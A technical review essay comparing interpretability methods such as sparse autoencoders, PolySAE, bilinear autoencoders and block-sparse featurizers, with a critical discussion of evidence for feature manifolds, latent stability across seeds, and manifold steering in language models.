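If latents should be off when the concept is absent, at x = 0, an SAE needs at least three atoms to represent the circle of points x = (cos θ, sin θ), and four with a standard encoder. A ReLU latent that is off at the origin is active on at most half the circle, but the decoder needs two active latents almost everywhere, because one latent alone produces only a straight ray. Two opposed pairs of atoms along the axes are enough.

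PolySAE might seem to need fewer latents, since its decoder can bend the path of a single latent. But its encoder is the same as an SAE's. With three latents, there are two possibilities. Some point on the circle may activate none of them. Otherwise, one latent is the only active one near its own preferred angle, where it has the same value at equal distances on either side, so two different points get the same code. PolySAE therefore also needs four latents. If z₁ to z₄ stand for right, left, up and down, two entries of s can be

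(z₁ − z₂)/√2 = cos θ/√2 and (z₃ − z₄)/√2 = sin θ/√2

The linear part of the decoder only has to multiply both by √2, and the squares and cubes contribute nothing.

They become useful if the circle ripples through more dimensions, like the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Let x = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The same four latents can still read θ from the first two coordinates. Now give s four entries:

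s₁ = (cos θ + sin θ)/2, s₂ = (cos θ − sin θ)/2, s₃ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, s₄ = (z₃ + z₄)/√2

These meet PolySAE's requirement that the columns of U are perpendicular and have length one. Since z₁ + z₂ is |cos θ| and z₃ + z₄ is |sin θ|, the decoder can compute

cos θ = s₁ + s₂, sin θ = s₁ − s₂, cos 2θ = 2(s₃² − s₄²), sin 2θ = 2(s₁² − s₂²)

Four latents now reconstruct a four-dimensional curve exactly, whereas an SAE needs at least five atoms, or eight in opposed pairs. However, the reconstruction is exact at only one radius. If the curve doubles in size, the squares quadruple, and the reconstructed ripple is twice as large as it should be. That would be a problem in GPT-2 small, whose weekday ring varies in radius. It is also unclear whether training would find this solution, since Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on compounds rather than curves.

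A BSF stores the flat circle in a single block of two directions. If those directions are the two axes, the block's coordinates are z_g = (cos θ, sin θ). This vector has length one at every angle, so the selection rule treats all points equally, and the decoder returns x exactly. This requires signed coordinates, because a ReLU would leave both coordinates nonzero on only a quarter of the circle and make both zero on the opposite quarter. The rippled curve needs a block of four directions. Blocks of two would split it, and the block for cos 2θ and sin 2θ would have the same coordinates at opposite points of the ring.

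| Design | Units for the flat circle | Numbers per point | What is lost | Units for the rippled circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 4 latents | 2 nonzero | which latents belong together; the fixed radius | 5 to 8 |
| Bilinear, one latent | 1 latent | 1 | the angle | 1, with three quarters of xxᵀ unexplained |
| Bilinear, exact | 3 latents | 3 | the difference between x and −x | 9 |
| PolySAE | 4 latents | 2 nonzero | the same as for an SAE | 4, at one radius |
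| BSF | 1 block | 2 | the fixed radius | 1 block of four directions |

The single bilinear latent represents only the constraint that defines the circle, and the block represents only the position.

### Why the published scores do not give a ranking

Koromilas and colleagues and Dooms and colleagues ran their main experiments on different language models, and Fel and colleagues ran theirs on image models. GPT-2 small comes closest to being a shared model. It was one of the models in the PolySAE experiments, Dooms and Gauderis tried an earlier bilinear autoencoder on it, and Dalili and Mahdavi tried SASA on it.

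The scores also measure different things. Koromilas and colleagues report the squared error on x without rescaling the activations. Their TopK SAEs have errors of 0.03 on Pythia 410M, 0.52 on GPT-2 small and 1.59 on Gemma 2 2B. Much of this fiftyfold range could come from the size of the activations, so the errors are not comparable even between models in the same study.

A method can have a low error on xxᵀ and a high error on x. If it returned −x in place of x, its error on xxᵀ would be zero, but its error on x would be four times the squared length of the activation. A low error on xxᵀ means that the code preserves the products of coordinates, which is useful for finding directions that vary together, but it does not show that the reconstruction could be put back into the language model.

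F1 measures how well a unit matches a chosen set of labels, so the score depends on the labels. Suppose a text mentions all seven days of the week equally often, and a block stores them on a circle. The block's length is the same for every day, so using it to detect Monday can do no better than labeling every day as Monday, which gives an F1 of 0.25. An SAE with a latent for Monday would score close to one. If the label is "day of the week" instead, the block scores one and each of the SAE's latents scores poorly. Tiling can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on how finely the labels divide the concept.

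Fel and colleagues' measure of smoothness has a similar bias. With 64 active blocks, their maps of where concepts appear in an image were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. Blocks should produce smoother maps whenever they group latents for a concept whose value changes gradually across an image, because the separate latents have to switch on and off while the block stays active.

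Description length comes closest to a common measure, because it counts the code, the dictionary and the remaining error. It still depends on the permitted error and on how the numbers are encoded. Applying it to a bilinear autoencoder requires further choices, because the latents are rarely exactly zero and so there is no short list of active units to transmit. Dooms and colleagues argue that description length is well defined for their method, but they compare reconstruction errors instead.

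A fair test would train every method on the same activations with the same scaling. It would give each dictionary the same number of weights and compare the methods at the same reconstruction error on x and the same number of bits per token. Measuring that error for the bilinear autoencoder requires first extracting a vector from its reconstruction of xxᵀ. The test should also group the SAE's latents, because a researcher looking for manifolds would do so. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, grouping closed most of the gap between the SAE and the BSF on known manifolds. The scores should include the recovery of planted manifolds and the effects of changing activations inside a real model.

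Several training runs per method are also necessary. When Koromilas and colleagues varied the ranks of PolySAE's quadratic and cubic terms on GPT-2 small, the error ranged from 0.55 to 0.79. A higher-rank decoder can do everything a lower-rank one can, so with perfect training its error would never be higher. Much of this 0.24 range must therefore come from training, while the TopK SAE and PolySAE differ in error by only 0.03 on that model.

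Most comparisons that use the same activations test one new method against an SAE. Fel and colleagues' test on artificial manifolds compares BSFs, SAEs, MFA and SMixAE, a method by Francel (2026) that also uses multidimensional units. It does not include PolySAE or a bilinear autoencoder. SMixAE recovered an average of 71% of each factor's variance, more than the SAE but much less than the BSFs. Allowing negative coordinates and selecting whole blocks by length raised its score to 85%. This is evidence for those two design choices, but the data were sums of points from low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure a BSF assumes.

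### Do SAEs find the same latents twice?

A method could score well on all these measures and still give a different dictionary each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched latents between SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs. They conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken for a complete list of the model's own features.

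Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents change between seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly activated on rare surface patterns in the text, but they were concentrated in subspaces of fairly low dimension that recurred across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the instability is not pure noise and that different SAEs often choose different directions within the same region. They also pooled distinct latents from several seeds into more stable SAEs without losing explained variance.

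The reproducible subspaces are informative only because they are low-dimensional. A full dictionary has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, so almost any two full dictionaries span the same space, namely the whole activation space.

### Whether more data helps

Some latents might differ simply because the SAEs have not seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They matched encoder weights and decoder atoms separately. If both matchings gave a latent the same partner, they counted the partners as agreeing. For a latent to count as shared, both cosine similarities also had to be at least 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

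| Training activations | Partners agree, ReLU | Shared, ReLU | Partners agree, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

At 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest SAEs, and the scores of automatic explanations did not improve steadily with more data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents become stable.

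The weaker criterion, agreement between partners, means little on its own. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small SAE's latent responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

More data clearly helps, but we cannot tell from the study how much two SAEs with different seeds would eventually share. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, the table overstates the agreement to expect between seeds. Some of the improvement could also come from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. With batches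 of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps, and 500 million for about 244,000.

### Why latents can vary within a stable subspace

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if they optimise the same objective, their data represent the same distribution, training approaches the best solution, and the solution is identifiable. Identifiability means that all the best solutions have the same latents, apart from their order.

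Manifolds can violate this condition. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE covers it with evenly spaced atoms. Rotating all the atoms together by any angle gives an equally good dictionary. The data determine the plane but not the position of the atoms within it, so training runs with different seeds can learn different positions, however much data they use.

However, Ghosh and colleagues' test would detect little instability on a flat circle. With six atoms, the worst case is a second SAE whose atoms lie halfway between those of the first. Each atom then has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so all six could pass the threshold of 0.7. On the rippled circle from the PolySAE example, six atoms shifted by the same amount have a similarity of (cos 30° + cos 60°)/2 = 0.68. All six would fail, although both sets of atoms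 span the same four dimensions. Manifolds that extend through several dimensions are therefore more likely than flat circles to explain unstable latents.

The values also have to be spread fairly evenly for different seeds to place atoms differently. If activations cluster at the seven weekdays, one atom per day may be better than atoms in between, and different seeds could then agree. A quantity such as the character count leaves more freedom in where to place the atoms.

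At least two arrangements other than a manifold can produce unstable latents in a stable subspace, so this pattern doesn't prove that a manifold is present. One is a concept that is multidimensional but not curved. If its values fill a round ball in four dimensions, the four coordinate axes and their opposites describe them no better than another set of perpendicular axes and their opposites, such as one containing (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The highest cosine similarity between directions from two such sets can be as low as 0.5.

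The dictionary may also be too small for all the rare concepts. Suppose 1,000 rare features share a 100-dimensional subspace, and each SAE has room for 200 of them. If each of two SAEs learns a random 200, they will have about 40 features in common, but both sets will normally span all 100 dimensions. This explanation seems to fit the rare surface patterns that Gerasimov and colleagues found at least as well as manifolds do. To distinguish the two explanations, one could collect the unstable latents from many seeds and plot the activations in their shared subspace. A manifold should appear as a continuous curve or surface, and rare features as separate rays.

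The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues show a similar gap between individual latents and their shared subspace, but across sparsity penalties instead of seeds. PolySAE may not remove the ambiguity. Koromilas and colleagues write that making the columns of U perpendicular removes the freedom to rotate them, but the columns stay perpendicular when rotated together. The squares and cubes fix the axes on which they act, but the data may still allow several equally good sets of atoms.

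If the choice of directions within a subspace is the main cause of instability, blocks should be more reproducible than latents, because rotating the directions inside a block leaves the block unchanged. Training BSFs and SAEs with several seeds on the same activations would be an easy way to test this. The existing evidence is mixed. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found that different training runs split different manifolds across two blocks, even on artificial data.

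## Is the manifold the right unit of interpretation?

After testing SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues concluded that interpretability methods should take geometric objects, and not only directions, as their basic units. Whether that is right depends on what a unit is for. Researchers need to recover a unit reliably across training runs and methods, and the model should use it in its computation. The unit should also shorten the description of what the model does, and combine with other units so that someone who understands the parts can work out the behaviour of the whole.

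Manifolds offer some advantage on each count. Individual SAE latents often change between training runs, while the subspaces they share tend to recur. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with curves when it breaks lines, and the computation is simpler to describe with those curves than with latents. Manifolds might also explain why steering with one SAE latent is often unreliable, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. For example, on a weekday ring of radius one, adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's gives a point midway between them in angle but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Switching to manifolds seems to lose little, since a direction is a straight manifold. But the claim that manifolds are the right unit is hard to test if lines, rings, clusters and filled clouds all count as manifolds, because almost any result will then support it.

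### Arches and waves from smooth data

Most of the curves in this literature first appeared in plots of principal components, and PCA produces curves from almost any data in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance along some variable. Statisticians call the simplest case the arch or horseshoe effect.

A random walk shows how little it takes. Suppose a model moved its activation by one random step of fixed length whenever the character count rose by one. In thousands of dimensions random steps are almost perpendicular, so the activations for counts m and n would be about √|m − n| steps apart. With N counts, component k then follows the wave cos(πkn/N), and its share of the variance is

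6/(π²k²)

or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. If u = πn/N, the first two components are cos u and cos 2u. Since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which is the arch. Adding the third component gives a twisting curve in space. The first six components hold 91% of the variance, although the path has no design at all. For the count curve in Haiku the corresponding figure is 95%, so neither that number nor the twisting shape is much evidence that the model arranged the counts for a purpose.

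The points in the arch really do follow these waves, since PCA only rotates the cloud and drops dimensions. That doesn't imply that the model needs the waves or uses them. A closed ring is somewhat better evidence than an arch, because a random walk would not bring December back to January. But the ring only shows that the model treats the two months as similar, and word statistics can produce that similarity.

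One possible control is to shuffle the labels. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) replaced PCA with a method that starts from a proposed shape, such as a circle for calendar dates. The shape fixes the ideal distance between any two dates, and the method looks for a linear projection of the activations, usually to three dimensions, that reproduces those distances. Its error, called stress, is the sum of the squared mismatches on new activations, divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. For a straight line fitted to durations in Llama 3.2 3B, the stress was about 0.11 with the true labels and 0.63 with shuffled ones.

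Shuffling excludes overfitting but not the arch effect, because it destroys the smooth relation between activation and label, which is all the arch needs. A stricter control would keep the smoothness and remove the network's contribution. Fel and colleagues came close when they passed a plain circle plus noise through their curve-detector block and two of its three loops almost disappeared. The boundary heads in Haiku are even better evidence, because their weights align the count curve with the width curve. Without such evidence, one has to change the activations and see what the model does.

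### Adding noise to a date

Tiblias and colleagues gave models short texts stating, for example, three people's dates of birth, followed by a cue such as "The oldest is". They added random noise to the first-layer activation at the last token of each date. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations have 3,072 dimensions, noise in two dimensions of the date subspace lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in the date subspace had less effect in later layers, perhaps because the model had already copied the date to other tokens.

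The date subspace therefore matters, but the test provides little evidence about the circle within it, because noise would destroy the date information no matter how the model arranged dates in that plane.

They also report that models with better-fitting manifolds answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across tasks and three Llama models. Differences between the tasks may account for much of this correlation. In the three tasks where the model had to pick out a season, a temperature or a phase of the day, the Llama models averaged 68% correct, and their fit scores (minus the logarithm of the stress) were all above 6. In the other five tasks they averaged 43%, and every score was below 4. Within the season task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the worst fit of the three models but the highest accuracy.

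The shape changed with the question. At the end of the prompt, birthdays lay on a circle when the question was who was oldest, but in clusters when it was who was born in summer. A concept may therefore not have one fixed manifold that a dictionary can store once. Several shapes also tended to fit almost equally well. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere gave a stress of 0.102 and a flat map 0.145. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may keep several valid geometries for the same concept.

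### Steering along a curve

Steering tests the shape more directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line.

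Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines it often jumped between days that are not neighbours. To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. The distance between two distributions p and q was

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when they are the same. They added up the distance from the steered outputs to the nearest ordinary output along each path.

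They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a series of outputs along the second curve, searched for activations that would produce them, and compared the resulting path with the activation curve.

| Task | Output distance, curve | Output distance, line | R² of recovered path | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
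| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to ordinary ones. The reverse test helps answer the arch objection because its target path comes from the outputs, but the search covered only 32 principal components of the activations.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. The fitted curve passes through the averages for all the intermediate answers, while the straight line skips them. A path of short straight steps from each day to the next would pass through the same averages and stay close to the ring. It might work just as well, but the experiment doesn't include this baseline. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where the activation mostly has to determine the next token, so similar geometry in the activations and outputs is less surprising than it would be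 in the middle of a computation. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is itself the answer in their tasks, and that they have not yet manipulated intermediate variables.

Their two-dimensional experiment is more informative about composition. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk over the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one of its coordinates changed the horizontal position on the grid while leaving the vertical position almost unchanged. The words' usual co-occurrences can't explain the sheet, because the grid arrangement existed only in the prompt.

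The researchers also trained a small video model to predict the movement of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with those in the outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations. The decoded images are more convincing. Midway along the straight path, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while along the curve it moved smoothly uphill.

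Two other studies support the same conclusion. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering in a straight line pushed a language model's predictions well outside the family of distributions it was meant to produce, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applied nonlinear steering to behaviours in open-ended answers from two small models and found it most effective where the manifold was strongly curved, as expected if curvature matters. This extends the evidence beyond calendars and numbers.

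### Manifolds in the strict sense

In mathematics, a manifold looks like flat space of a fixed dimension near every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for its input tokens before the first layer, lie on a manifold. On a manifold of dimension k, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token grows roughly as rᵏ when r is small, so a plot of the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of r should be a straight line of slope k. A significant change of slope at a small radius is evidence against a smooth manifold.

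The test rejected the hypothesis at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B, and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B. Many of these tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, in which the slope can never rise but can fall as r outgrows the thinner directions of the cloud. The test rejected this hypothesis in three of the models, at far fewer tokens.

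About one token in a thousand failed the test, and a single exception is enough to show that the surface is not smooth everywhere. Passing the test does not establish that the rest is smooth. The estimated dimension also varied widely. For GPT-2 at small radii, a quarter of the estimates were 20 or below and a quarter were 531 or above. The main uncertainty is what counts as a small radius, which the researchers judged by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If they set the cutoff too high, a rejection might only mean that the surface is sharply curved.

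These results concern a whole vocabulary at the input, whereas the claims about weekdays and character counts concern one concept in a later layer. The full set of activations wouldn't be a manifold even if the linear representation hypothesis were true. If three concepts have one direction each and only one is present at a time, the activations lie on three rays that meet at the origin, and near the origin they don't form a line or a plane. The additive mixture of manifolds isn't a manifold either, because its dimension changes with the concepts present. Robinson and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with a model built from manifolds, but they count against theories that treat all the embeddings as one smooth surface.

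Interpretability researchers usually defend a looser use of "manifold". Bhalla and colleagues use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. They adopt the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations meet it. This is reasonable as long as nobody relies on properties the activations may lack. For example, smoothness justifies interpolating between observed values, but seven clusters for the days of the week would not justify it without a test of intermediate inputs such as "very late on Monday". Many of the shapes that bilinear autoencoders and block-sparse featurizers find look more like clusters or filled clouds, so "low-dimensional region" would be a safer name for them.

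### Maps that can find anything

Researchers who look beyond straight directions have far more ways to find what they expect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The test uses an invertible map that rewrites an activation as a list of new variables. Researchers replace one variable with its value from another input, map the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network. The network passes if its output changes as it would under the algorithm.

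Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can appear to implement any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption, for example, is that different inputs give different activations. A powerful map can then recover the input and rearrange the variables to suit the algorithm, so the map performs the computation credited to the network. In one experiment, language models with random weights scored 100% when tested for an algorithm that identifies which of two people receives something. The smallest trained models they tested also passed, although they could not do this task. Encouragingly, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed.

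Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise for linear maps. There seems to be no corresponding result for quadratic forms, but counting free coefficients gives some idea of how flexible they are. In 1,024 dimensions, an unrestricted quadratic form has 524,800 coefficients, so it can usually fit arbitrary values on that many activations. A form of rank two has only 2,047, about as many as two directions. Low degree alone is therefore a weak restriction, while low rank removes most of the free coefficients. Even a linear function can fit arbitrary labels on 1,024 activations, so both linear and quadratic maps need testing on new data.

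Bilinear autoencoders have some further protection because their latents are learned independently of the algorithm a researcher has in mind. Searching 8,192 latents for one that fits a hypothesis weakens that protection. Low rank and tests on new data probably answer the objection in practice, but they don't resolve the dilemma, since no principle determines how complicated a map can be before its success stops being informative.

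Wurgaft and colleagues propose a different restriction: fitting manifolds only to activations that occur naturally. This keeps a curve out of regions that the model's activations never reach, but it does not determine the order in which the curve passes through the averages. In their experiments, that order came from the calendar, the alphabet or the number line. They say that a method that could find the order without labels would be much more widely applicable.

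### How common are manifolds?

Most concepts may still be one-dimensional. There is little evidence either way, and nobody appears to have counted how many of a model's features need more than one dimension.

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous, but their main evidence comes from concepts they chose because the concepts' values vary continuously. Tiblias and colleagues recovered more than 60,000 manifolds, but nearly all of these are fits to the same few quantities, repeated across models, layers, positions and candidate shapes. Searches that start without a concept in mind have been less productive. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found few manifolds besides those for days, months and years. None of the six bilinear latents that Dooms and colleagues picked by index had an obvious smooth curve.

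These searches could easily miss manifolds, particularly if dilution spreads them over many latents. The result also depends on whether one counts concepts or measures their share of the computation. Most people, places and products are either present in a text or absent, so a list of concepts will contain far more of them than of ordered quantities. But a quantity such as the position in a line applies to every token, and could account for more of the computation than thousands of rare names. Some important behaviours seem to need only one dimension. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, and Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the concepts on which they have not yet tested their account.

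### A case for atoms

Directions and manifolds can be compatible descriptions. If latents reconstruct a curve accurately, as they do for the character count in Haiku, they must also preserve its shape. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that directions may be the more fundamental description.

They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a fixed dictionary, with nonnegative strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling. They also assume that the features combine freely, so that every set of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, they prove that no other such dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer atoms per activation. A dictionary with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least twice as many for a single activation. They also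 prove a theorem called the recovery principle, which implies that larger SAEs should recover more of the true atoms, starting with the most common.

They tested this on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas PCA mostly found no shared directions. In three hierarchies, including those of places and species, the largest SAEs were best at recovering both general and specific features. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back at larger ones, which the usual accounts of feature splitting would not predict.

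The theory stops applying when features form rings. If a concept contributes a vector u for one value and −u for the opposite value, adding the two codes gives a combination of at most 2K atoms that cancels exactly, which the theory rules out. A narrow ring displaced from the origin avoids this, because three atoms that are always active together can represent it. But those atoms don't combine freely, and rotating all three about the ring's axis gives another dictionary that works just as well. The theorem therefore supports treating freely combining features as separate atoms, but its failure here is a reason to treat the ring as one unit.

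The 70% result supports directions as the unit of interpretation, but it comes from models that produce one vector for a whole text, so it may not carry over to activations inside a language model. The other 30% aren't necessarily manifolds either.

### Fillers and roles

Neither atoms nor manifolds explain how a model keeps track of which concept goes where. A plain sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same for any order of the digits. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, therefore propose pairs as the basic structure. A filler, such as a digit or a word, has a vector f, and a role, such as "second" or "subject", has a vector r. The model represents the pair by all the products of their entries, f ⊗ r, and adds up the pairs. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

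f₂ ⊗ r₁ₛₜ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ₙd + f₇ ⊗ r₃ᵣd

If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the filler in any position.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to small networks that copy or reverse six-digit sequences. With the fitted encoding in place of its own, a network still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time. They also fitted it to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", where it explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three large language models. Differences between the fitted vectors predicted analogies between sentences about as well as the models' own activations did.

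The sentences all had the same form, and the researchers specified the roles by hand. If the filler vectors have enough dimensions, the formula is also no more restrictive than giving each word-role pair its own direction. A good fit then shows mainly that the contributions of the three positions are additive. The proposal is compatible with manifolds, since the fillers could themselves lie on a curve. Haiku's character count and line width look a little like this, since they are the same kind of quantity in two roles.

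### Composition as the criterion

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, do not choose a unit in advance. They ask that an explanation consist of parts one can describe separately, that the parts together reproduce the model's behaviour, and that each part match the component it describes. Among sufficiently accurate explanations, they prefer the one with the shortest total description. That total consists of the diagram of how the components connect, the components themselves, and the effort of relating each component to concepts a person understands.

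Replacing one set of components with a more compact one is an improvement only if the first two parts shrink by at least as much as the third grows. Gauderis and colleagues mention that this condition could fail for nonlinear components, which might shorten the description of a model but be harder to interpret. The concern applies to their own work, since Dooms and Gauderis also developed bilinear autoencoders.

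The rule gives different answers for the two best-studied cases. In the line-breaking circuit, two curves and a rotation replace up to a hundred interactions, but explaining them takes a plot and some trigonometry. For month sums in Llama 3.1 8B, the month ring helps describe the input and the answer but does little to shorten the account of the addition, which the model does using circles that represent ordinary numbers. By this rule, the right unit depends on the computation that uses it, so surveying the shapes in activations is not enough to identify it.

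The weak point is the third part of the description length. Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee that compression improves an explanation only if their code gives shorter descriptions to components that people find easier to understand. They report no experiment showing which code does this, and none of these studies has tested whether people find a ring in a plot easier to understand than seven latents named after the days of the week.
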